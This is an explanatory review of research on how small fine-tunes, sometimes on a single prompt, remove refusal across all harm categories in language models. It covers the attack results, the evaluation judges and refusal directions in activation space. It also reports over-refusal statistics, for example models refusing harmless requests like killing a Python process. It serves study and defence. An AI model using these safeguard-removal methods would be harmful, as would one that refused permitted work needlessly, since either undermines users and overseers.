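# Why Narrow Training Signals Generalize to Broad Changes in Refusal Behavior

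## What is refusal, and what does fine-tuning change?

A language model refuses when it declines a request, whether or not it is able to fulfill it. For example, a commercial chatbot asked for a phishing email will usually answer that it cannot help, although it can write persuasive emails. Developers train this behavior into their models before release to make them less useful to people who want to commit fraud, write malware or harass someone. Further training can remove the behavior, sometimes even for requests far outside the topic of that training.

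### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation passes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms its input using weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and eight billion weights (the "8B" in its name).

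Activations, by contrast, differ with every text. At each layer, the model holds a list of often several thousand numbers for each token. The layer uses this list to compute changes, which it adds to the numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the list as an interpretation that the model keeps revising. For example, the token "bank" starts out ambiguous, and nearby words such as "mud" and "fish" shift its numbers toward the riverside sense.

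A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one axis per number, so we can talk about directions in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode many properties of a text as directions. The further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly the model represents that property. We calculate this by multiplying each of the point's numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. Suppose a layer had just three numbers per token, and the direction for "this is about bridges" were (0, 0.6, 0.8). A token with activations (2, 1, 4) would score 0 + 0.6 + 3.2 = 3.8, and one with activations (2, 1, −1) would score −0.2.

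Correlation with a property is weak evidence that a direction affects the model's behavior, so researchers also push the model's activations along the direction and watch what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known case, in which Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they turned it up far beyond its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Models also seem to represent more properties than they have numbers per layer, so the directions must overlap a little, and pushing along one slightly affects others.

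Refusal appears to have a direction too. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) located it in chat models by taking the difference between each model's average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. Cancelling that direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

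### How developers teach refusal

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across hundreds of billions of tokens or more. A model that predicts chemistry textbooks and hacking forums well has picked up some chemistry and some hacking. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much depends on this stage by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without text about dual-use biology. The filtered models scored poorly on questions about that subject and resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to teach it to them. The paper notes that safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of further training. Its main test measured knowledge, not refusal, but the result is relevant to refusal because restoring a suppressed ability takes less training than teaching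 a missing one.

Refusal training mostly happens after pretraining, in two stages. In supervised training, the developer collects example requests and replies, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *XSTest* that, by OpenAI's account, an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe requests helpfully, and OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

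The behavior that graders reward has changed over time. OpenAI's o3 learned to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a question about igniting fireworks, which o3 answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused when it sounded malicious, although both versions sought the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the reply itself, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a polite refusal with useful alternatives might earn 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Models trained this way often give a general, harmless answer where an older model would have refused, which makes refusals harder to count.

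The choice of method also affects the network's internal computation. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught refusal to three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters using plain supervised examples, examples with written reasoning, and preferences between replies. Training on the examples with reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models.

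Models already refuse some harmful requests before post-training. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that three pretrained models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) declined between 15% and 48% of harmful requests. Pretrained models can also roughly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of three pretrained models. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, it ranked the harmful one higher 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% for the chat models built from those pretrained models. Vocabulary explains some of this, since a classifier based only on which words occurred reached 83% to 85%. Most likely, post-training links a distinction the model can already make to a refusal it previously gave only some of the time.

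Losing refusal therefore exposes capabilities the model already had, without adding knowledge, and the damage depends on how extensive those capabilities are.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the KL penalty

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, on a smaller set of data or with a new reward. A clinic might fine-tune a model on 500 of its appointment letters so that the model writes in the clinic's style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including weights that help produce replies on subjects that don't appear in the letters.

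Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the change to each table of weights as the product of two thin tables. Changing a 1,000-by-1,000 table might then take only 8,000 numbers instead of a million. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, this cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

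A KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty penalizes a model for drifting from its original behavior. It compares the probability *p* that the model now gives each possible next token with the probability *q* that the original model gave it, and sums *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens. If the original model began letters with "Dear" 90% of the time and "Hello" 10%, a shift to 85% and 15% gives a penalty of about 0.01, and a shift to 50% and 50% gives about 0.51. Developers usually compute the penalty on the training prompts, so it doesn't directly penalize changes on other prompts.

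### Measuring refusal and harm

Researchers measure refusal by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and classifying the replies. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 requests, ten for each of 44 harm categories. It gives each category equal weight because earlier lists leaned heavily toward a few topics, such as fraud, and had little on others, such as self-harm. An uneven list makes it hard to tell whether a change in one category has spread to the rest. Of the 56 models tested, 27 fulfilled between 20% and 50% of the requests, so a model may be well short of total refusal before any further fine-tuning. On average, the models fulfilled about one in ten harassment requests, but nearly all of them gave legal advice, which the benchmark also lists as a risk because its categories reflect what developers chose to forbid as well as what is dangerous.

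A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a list of harmful requests, so researchers also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 such harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), along with 200 unsafe counterparts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces part of the problem to stock refusal phrases in the training data, which lead models to rely on surface cues. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced over-refusal at a comparable level of safety.

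Over-refusal did not predict safety in an audit of 21 open models. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts and complied with 12% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both measures.

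Most papers on fine-tuning and safety report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge classifies as fulfilled. This rate depends on the kind of judge used. The simplest kind uses phrase matching, in which a program searches the reply for strings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. The alternative is a second language model that reads the reply and classifies it.

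Different scoring methods can give the same reply opposite labels. Suppose someone asks a model for an email that will trick bank customers into giving up their passwords, and the model replies, "Phishing emails imitate a company that people trust. Banks advise customers to check the sender's address and report anything odd." Phrase matching records a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal phrase, even though the reply doesn't help the fraudster. If the model instead opened with "I'm sorry, I can't encourage this" and then wrote the email anyway, phrase matching would record a refusal. Under the rule that Xie and colleagues use, the first reply counts as a refusal, since nothing in it serves the request, and the second counts as fulfillment. Al Hasan and Biswas have a third label, safe compliance, which probably fits the first reply best, though a strict judge could call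 that reply evasion.

Replies that neither refuse nor provide harmful content are common enough to distort results. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts both for refusal phrases and for harm, and the two scores conflicted on 9,653 of them. In 92% of these conflicts, the reply contained no recognizable refusal and nothing the harm classifier rated unsafe. Scoring methods can disagree much more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent three open models harmful requests translated into less common languages. Phrase matching counted 96.0% of the attempts as successful, while a model judge that looked for specific and convincing answers counted 2.7%. Of the 50 final replies they examined from one model, 31 had simply translated the request back into English.

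Even so, some developers treat the two outcomes as opposites. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, defines refusal accuracy as one minus the attack success rate. This is consistent if an attack "succeeds" whenever the model fails to refuse, but it doesn't measure how much usable help the model gave. Stricter judges try to measure that help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a scorer for how useful a harmful answer is, after finding that tricks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse. The rubric in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) labels a reply harmful only if it contains concrete information that materially assists the request.

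Model judges are more accurate than phrase matching, but how much more depends on the replies they are judging. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human labels and 0 is chance, Xie and colleagues scored phrase matching at 37, an unmodified GPT-4o at 79 and the best specially trained judge at 84. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did only slightly better than chance on average on 6,442 human-checked samples from adversarial tests, where replies look unlike those the judges learned from. Judges agree more about refusal than about harm. The two that Al Hasan and Biswas compared gave nearly identical over-refusal rates across models (*r* = 0.99) but diverged on harmful compliance (*r* = 0.36), where one judge's rate for Llama-3.1-8B was ten times the other's. A reported change in refusal is therefore usually more reliable than a precise figure for harm, and attack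 success rates from papers that use different judges are not directly comparable.

### The puzzle

A model fine-tuned to answer one kind of request it used to refuse often becomes less likely to refuse other kinds too. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) report that training confined to a single, fairly mild harm category weakened refusal broadly across the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench.

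Researchers have offered four families of explanation, and more than one could be true at once:

- All harm categories share an internal refusal signal, so training that weakens the signal for one category weakens it for the others.
- Narrow training changes the persona, the character the model plays, and a character willing to help with one harmful request is willing to help with many.
- A broad change fits the narrow training data as well as a narrow change would, and the training process reaches the broad one more easily.
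- Safety behavior is unusually delicate, so that even small changes to the weights disturb it, whatever the training was about.

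## How widely does refusal change after a very small fine-tune?

Fine-tuning language models on a few examples, or on examples that are all about one thing, has damaged refusal broadly. The earliest experiments used a handful of examples on mixed topics. The damage stayed broad when researchers cut the training data down to one topic, and then to one prompt.

### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's online service. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. The percentages below measure harmful output by counting only replies rated 5, which leaves out replies that neither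 refused nor fully helped.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

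The starting points differ because each dataset had its own system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). For the identity-changing data, the table gives the highest figure from training runs of several lengths.

Each harmful example paired a harmful instruction with a reply that carried it out. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of them cost less than 20 cents and raised its harmfulness rate nearly as much as fine-tuning on a hundred. Llama-2's rate rose a little more slowly, reaching 50% with ten examples and 80% with fifty, with no further rise at a hundred.

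The identity-changing examples contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. They taught the model to present itself as a new assistant that puts obedience first, and to carry out harmless instructions in that role. Qi and colleagues kept the new identity in the prompt when they tested the models. The original models produced nothing harmful with the same prompt, so the fine-tuning clearly made the difference. But the 87% and 72% rates come from models that had just been told to obey, so we can't infer from them how often the same models would refuse someone using an ordinary prompt. Training length also mattered a lot, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was only 7% after the shortest run.

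Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that a company might use to make a model more helpful. They did much less damage than the harmful examples, but a rise from 5.5% to 31.8% is still large for data not meant to weaken safety. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories in both models.

None of these runs left a topic out of the training data to test whether refusals on it would also change. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) came closer to such a test, using a model ten times the size of Qi and colleagues' Llama. Its training data covered many kinds of harm but not copyright, and its test included 103 copyright questions. Fine-tuning reduced refusals on those questions too. The fine-tuned model refused at most twice in each of the seven other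 categories.

### One prompt, 44 categories

Russinovich and colleagues went much further in February 2026, training on a single request for a fake news article. The request mentions no violence, illegal activity or explicit content. They supplied no example answer and used reinforcement learning with a second model as the judge. They ran this on 15 open models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters each.

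GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, changed the most. Its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 13% to 93%. Before the training, the model fulfilled none of the ten requests in 25 of the benchmark's 44 categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. Afterwards it fulfilled nine of ten in each of those three. Fake news itself rose from two to ten, and 24 other categories also reached ten. The most resistant categories were sexual crimes and violations of personal privacy, where the model fulfilled six of ten after training. Ten requests per category are too few to reliably distinguish eight from ten, but enough to distinguish zero from nine.

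All 15 models fulfilled more SORRY-Bench requests after this training. The average rose from 43% to 92%, and the final rates ranged from 76% to 98%. GPT-OSS-20B started unusually low. Some of the high starting rates reflect the benchmark's milder categories, such as legal and medical advice, but a few of the models were not very safe to begin with. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 78%, so its rise to 96% provides little evidence about how refusal breaks down.

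The selected results below show the range. The StrongREJECT score here measures how useful harmful answers are, using a different set of requests. The last column gives accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | SORRY-Bench attack success | StrongREJECT score (out of 100) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13% → 93% | 0.2 → 46 | 69% → 56% |
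| Gemma-2-9B | 11% → 84% | 0.6 → 55 | 56% → 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% → 98% | 2 → 72 | 75% → 74% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37% → 76% | 18 → 64 | 79% → 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47% → 97% | 12 → 64 | 81% → 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70% → 97% | 34 → 65 | 59% → 25% |

After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B went from refusing most SORRY-Bench requests to fulfilling 93% of them. But it scored 46 out of 100 on StrongREJECT, which measures how usable the harmful help is, so its answers were often less useful than that success rate suggests.

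General ability matters because a model that training has broken will also stop refusing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B purely to maximize its harm score, and its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but be of little use to a criminal. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, improved slightly on four of six general tests, including school mathematics (79% to 83%), and lost ground mainly on instruction following. Other models declined more. Qwen3-14B dropped from 92% to 71% on the same mathematics test, and one of the DeepSeek models did badly at following instructions, as the table shows. On average, the models largely kept their general ability, but some did not.

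In *Fool's Gold* (2026), another team used the same reinforcement learning method to remove refusal from Qwen3-14B. The team had first trained the model to give convincing but faulty answers if anyone removed its refusals. After the attack, more than half of the model's answers contained a serious flaw, compared with 7% to 8% for a model without this defense. A model can therefore lose nearly all of its refusals without becoming as dangerous as that loss suggests.

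Microsoft, whose researchers conducted the 15-model study, cautions in its summary against concluding that current safety training is ineffective. It argues that this training reduces harmful output in many real deployments and that developers should rerun their safety tests whenever they adapt a model.

### How narrow was the signal?

The prompt was about fake news, but none of the reward criteria were specific to that topic. The judge scored each reply on how fully it did what the user asked, how harmful it was and how much detail it gave.

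The judge ranked the model's replies to only one prompt, so the model got no direct evidence that complying with a request for malware would also score well. Suppose the model wrote a refusal, an article with a warning attached, a bland article and an alarming one. The judge would rank the alarming article highest and the refusal lowest. The model could fit that ranking by learning to write alarming articles whenever someone asks for fake news, but it could fit it equally well by learning to do whatever the user asks, however harmful. Training didn't discourage the broader lesson, because it included no other harmful request for which refusing would have scored better. The KL penalty was computed on the same prompt, so it didn't directly protect other refusals either.

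Calling this training narrow without qualification would therefore be an overstatement. A reward for a convincing headline, for example, would have been much narrower.

Training on more topics added little. Russinovich and colleagues also trained the 15 models on a much larger set of harmful requests, and scored each approach by multiplying attack success by the share of general ability each model retained. The larger set averaged 81% and the single prompt 79%. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used reinforcement learning on 64 prompts from 16 harm categories, reaching an average attack success rate of 96% on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ten prompts were enough to reach 89% on Llama-3-8B. Both papers tested four of the same models on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. Those models fulfilled 97% to 99.6% of the requests after the 64-prompt training and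 78% to 95% after the one-prompt training. Some of this gap probably comes from the papers' different judges and training methods, since Russinovich and colleagues' own larger set brought the same four models to only 82% to 90%.

The general reward may have taught much the same lesson whatever the prompts were about, or all the categories may depend on something shared inside the model that one prompt is enough to reach. Russinovich and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, suggesting that the training suppresses safety behaviors the categories share, but their behavioral results fit both. To help tell these explanations apart, one could keep the prompt and narrow the reward, or mix in harmful requests on other topics and reward the model for refusing them. The paper reports neither experiment. All its one-prompt runs also use the same prompt, so we don't know whether another mild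 request would work as well.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studied systems that briefly retrain a model on a few examples before it answers, then discard the change. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training on harmful examples from one category weakened refusal in almost all the others. This training used no reward, which suggests that rewarding harm in general isn't necessary for a broad effect. However, every example showed the model complying with a harmful request, and a model could also learn from this to comply more generally.

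*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found, in three models, that a change learned from harmless data spread to harmful requests only when no narrower shortcut fitted the data.

### An image model that changed less broadly

Russinovich and colleagues tried the same approach on an image generator, where the change spread much less. They started from a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned for safety, and trained it on 200 prompts about sexual content. A second model scored each image for harmfulness, and the training favored the highest-scoring images.

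The share of harmful images rose from 56% to nearly 90% on new sexual prompts. The increases were smaller and less consistent on prompts about violence and disturbing scenes. Training on ten prompts instead of 200 produced a broadly similar pattern. So training on 200 prompts about one topic affected other topics less in this image model than training on a single prompt did in the language models.

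The paper's proposed explanation is that a language model already has the abilities that refusal hides, so removing refusal makes them available without further learning. An image model may have seen far fewer examples of some kinds of harmful image, and its safety training may have partly suppressed the concepts themselves. Training it on sexual content doesn't teach it to draw violence, which it would have to learn or relearn separately.

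This is plausible, but the authors offer it as a possibility and don't test it.

The comparison has other problems. This image generator can't decline in words and instead produces a milder picture, so it may have no general habit of refusal that fine-tuning could remove. The safety-tuned version was already producing harmful images for more than half of the sexual prompts, which makes it a weak example of a safe model. A cleaner test would check whether the original image model, before any safety training, could produce the violent and disturbing images. If it could, a lack of ability would be a poor explanation for why the change spread so little.

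### Larger and newer models

Few published tests have used larger models, and none seems to have trained a language model above 20 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on a single prompt. The closest evidence comes from supervised training on small sets of harmful examples.

Antonelli and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on five examples. The share of requests that the model fulfilled at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 94% for Llama-3-70B and from 2% to 78% for Qwen3-32B. Allowing ten tries makes these figures look more dramatic than they are. If a model fulfilled a request 25% of the time, and the tries were independent, it would succeed at least once in ten tries 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94% of the time, so it could reach 94% on this measure while still refusing on most tries.

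In a control experiment from the same paper, the models trained only on the text of the request, with no harmful examples. Llama-3-8B went from 2% to as much as 24%, but the two larger models barely changed. In those two, at least, the damage depended on the content of the examples and did not come from a little retraining alone. According to the paper, a 120-billion-parameter model also lost its safeguards completely when trained through a commercial fine-tuning service.

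Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on 64 harmful examples and measured the results with the StrongREJECT score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version, so size offered no visible protection. But each figure is the worst outcome from a search over many training runs, which makes it better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve than of what a developer would see after fine-tuning the model once. Hossain and colleagues describe these tests of larger models as preliminary, and most of their 21 main models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

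Results from a single fine-tune deserve some caution. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), whose tests included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, found that safety scores varied between repeated fine-tunes of the same model. A difference of a few points between two models could easily come from this variation, but a jump from 13% to 93% is too large to be noise.

The lack of tests on larger models matters because the dangerous capabilities revealed by removing safeguards grow with model size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found this by comparing Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes before and after removing their safeguards. Llama-3 and Qwen3 are also now well behind the best open-weight models, so even the 32- and 70-billion-parameter results may be a poor guide to current models.

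## Do all harm categories share one internal signal for refusal?

Training on fake news could weaken a model's refusals of malware requests if the same internal signal triggers refusal of both. Suppose requests for fake news, malware and threatening letters all push the model's activations in one direction, and the model refuses once the activations have moved far enough. Training that makes the model less sensitive to that direction would then weaken refusal on every topic, including topics absent from the training data.

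A shared signal can explain why narrow training changes refusal broadly only if the signal exists and much of the model's refusal behavior depends on it. Researchers have tested both conditions by adding directions to models' activations and removing them.

### Finding the direction

As a formula, the refusal direction *r* is:

*r* = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

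Suppose a layer had two numbers per token, which averaged (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0). The second number contributes nothing because its average is the same for both sets, even if it varies a lot from one request to the next. But the direction includes any average difference between the sets, even one unrelated to harm. If the harmful requests mentioned computers more often, the direction would partly represent the topic of computers.

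The projection of an activation onto a direction is the part of the activation that lies along that direction. If someone walks northeast, the projection of the walk onto north is the distance they covered northward. Removing the refusal direction means subtracting each activation's projection onto it and keeping the rest, just as subtracting the northward part of the walk would leave only the eastward part.

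*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested whether one direction controls refusal in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers computed each model's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. All 13 models refused far less with the direction removed and far more with it added. With it added, for example, Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little damage to general ability, so the drop in refusals wasn't a side effect of broken models. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on school mathematics, for instance, fell from 91.2% to 90.8%.

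The harmful instructions came from four collections, and one direction worked for most of them, which is good evidence of a shared signal. But an average over mixed requests can't show how much each category relies on that signal. According to the paper, the direction's meaning is also unclear, and it could represent "harm" or "danger".

The models also still refused some requests after the direction was removed. Llama-2-70B fulfilled 63% of harmful requests with no system prompt but only 4% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models. In Llama-2, at least, something besides this direction can produce a refusal.

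### A toy example

A simple formula shows how training on one category could affect another. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above zero, and

refusal score = *a* × (signal along the shared direction) − *b*

where *a* is the model's sensitivity to the signal and *b* is the amount of evidence it needs before refusing. Let *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. We then train the model to comply with requests in category A, and only those. Here are two changes that would achieve this:

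| Request | Signal | Score before training | Score if *a* falls to 0.5 | Score after a correction for A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 4 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Category B | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | −2 | −2.75 | −2 |

Both changes bring category A down to −1, so they fit the training data equally well. But cutting *a* also ends refusal in category B, while the correction for A leaves B at 3. Raising *b* from 3 to 9 would also affect B, taking A to −1 and B to −3.

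The shared signal makes the spread possible, but it doesn't explain why training would change *a* or *b* when a correction for A would be enough. That depends on which change training reaches more easily. The formula also doesn't distinguish a model that has become less sensitive to the signal from one in which harmful requests no longer produce it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the refusals concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. In others, which had nothing to do with safety, the model refused because the request was incomplete, required an ability the model lacks, or treated the model as a person with a body and a past.

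They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the 11 directions were clearly not identical. Repeated estimates for the same kind of refusal, using different prompts, usually reached 0.95 or more, which rules out sampling noise as the main cause of the differences. Some of the pairs were:

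| Pair of refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
| Inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice | 0.73 |
| Help with crimes and requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 |
| Help with crimes and incomplete requests | 0.40 |

The first three rows matter most for explaining why narrow training has broad effects. SORRY-Bench sorts its 44 categories into four broad groups, and the similarities between the directions for those groups ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. The lower similarities mostly come from comparing safety refusals with other kinds of refusal.

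A cosine of 0.5 is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because most of these directions were measured from the same pool of harmless requests. If the average activations for harmless requests, incomplete requests and hate speech were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the harmless average to the other two would meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. So two kinds of refused request could score 0.5 while being no more similar to each other than either is to harmless requests. A cosine of 0.92, or an angle of about 23 degrees, is much harder to explain this way.

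Despite their differences, the 11 directions acted much like a single control when the researchers added them. Each made Gemma refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The safety directions were more powerful, but the others had similar effects at higher strengths. With the crime direction added at moderate strength, Gemma refused 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person added at twice that strength, it refused 100% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones.

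The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. With the crime direction, 88% of Gemma's refusals appealed to harm or ethics, while all of its refusals cited the limits of an AI with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

Removing directions exposed larger differences. Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma and retested it on requests it had previously refused. The model no longer refused any requests about hate speech, crimes or inappropriate topics, and it refused only 6% of those for unqualified advice. But it still refused 34% to 45% of requests in each of the four non-safety groups. Refusals in the harm categories therefore seem to depend on something that the other refusals depend on only in part.

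Removing a direction computed from only one harm category usually left most refusals in place. On requests covering all 11 categories, removing the crime direction ended 14% of refusals in Gemma, 39% in Llama-3-8B and 48% in Qwen-7B. Removing the hate-speech direction from Gemma ended fewer than 1%. Removing directions computed from a mixture of sources worked much better in Gemma, ending 43% to 79% of refusals on average, depending on how the researchers chose the prompts.

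A likely explanation is that a direction computed from one topic mixes harm with the topic itself, as in the example about computers above. Averaging over many topics cancels much of the topic and leaves more of what the harmful requests share. If every category instead had its own refusal mechanism, the hate-speech direction should at least have ended refusals of hate speech, which the test pool included.

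Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features most specific to refused requests. In one middle layer of Gemma, 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Lists this long probably include many features that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones, so the overlap may look larger than it is. Features on only a few lists often concerned a particular subject or style, such as veiled threats or legal disclaimers. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core plus more specialized parts.

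### How far does the sharing extend?

Refusals for very different reasons can have a lot in common. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusing a dangerous request with refusing a question that the model can't answer, such as one about a person who doesn't exist. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, in which each type of refused prompt had its own closely matched harmless version. This avoids the triangle problem because the two refusal directions are no longer measured from the same harmless prompts.

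In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from a model's activations was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals due to lack of knowledge, but one trained on the latter was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Safety refusal may therefore lie closer to the core that the two kinds of refusal share.

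Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found much less overlap in Gemma-2-9B between harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for these two categories had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. Removing features associated with harmful requests cut refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features associated with questions about the model cut refusal of those questions to 35%, while refusal of harmful requests stayed at 95%.

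These experiments used only 10 to 20 prompts of each type, and Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge that many directions would separate so few examples perfectly. The exact cosine therefore deserves little weight. The removal results are more convincing because they are so lopsided, although one prompt could account for a difference of five points.

A model can also refuse because it was told to. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fusion. Removing the directions behind safety refusals did little to stop this. They also could not reliably control it with five directions computed from examples of the model refusing and complying with harmless requests. The "refusal direction" therefore seems to carry something more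 specific to harmful requests, and is not a general switch for refusing. The explanation for spread across harm categories requires this specificity.

### Several directions can each control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an automated search for directions instead of relying on differences between averages. Adding a direction had to produce refusals, and removing it had to end them while leaving harmless answers largely unchanged.

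The search found cones of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In two dimensions, a cone is the wedge between two arrows, and every direction inside it mixes the two in positive amounts. The cones had up to five dimensions, but as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside them worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that removing one direction is enough. If several switches wired in series control a lamp, turning off any one of them puts it out. Wang and colleagues similarly found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals and that further directions added little. However, different methods of computing that direction gave different directions, which worked about equally well.

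The directions in a cone could still all reflect one mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether they were independent. Removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, because each layer transforms what it receives from the one before, so being perpendicular didn't make them independent. They then searched for directions that didn't affect each other's strength at any layer, and found several that still influenced refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four of these together ended more refusals than removing the usual single direction, so part of refusal must lie outside that direction.

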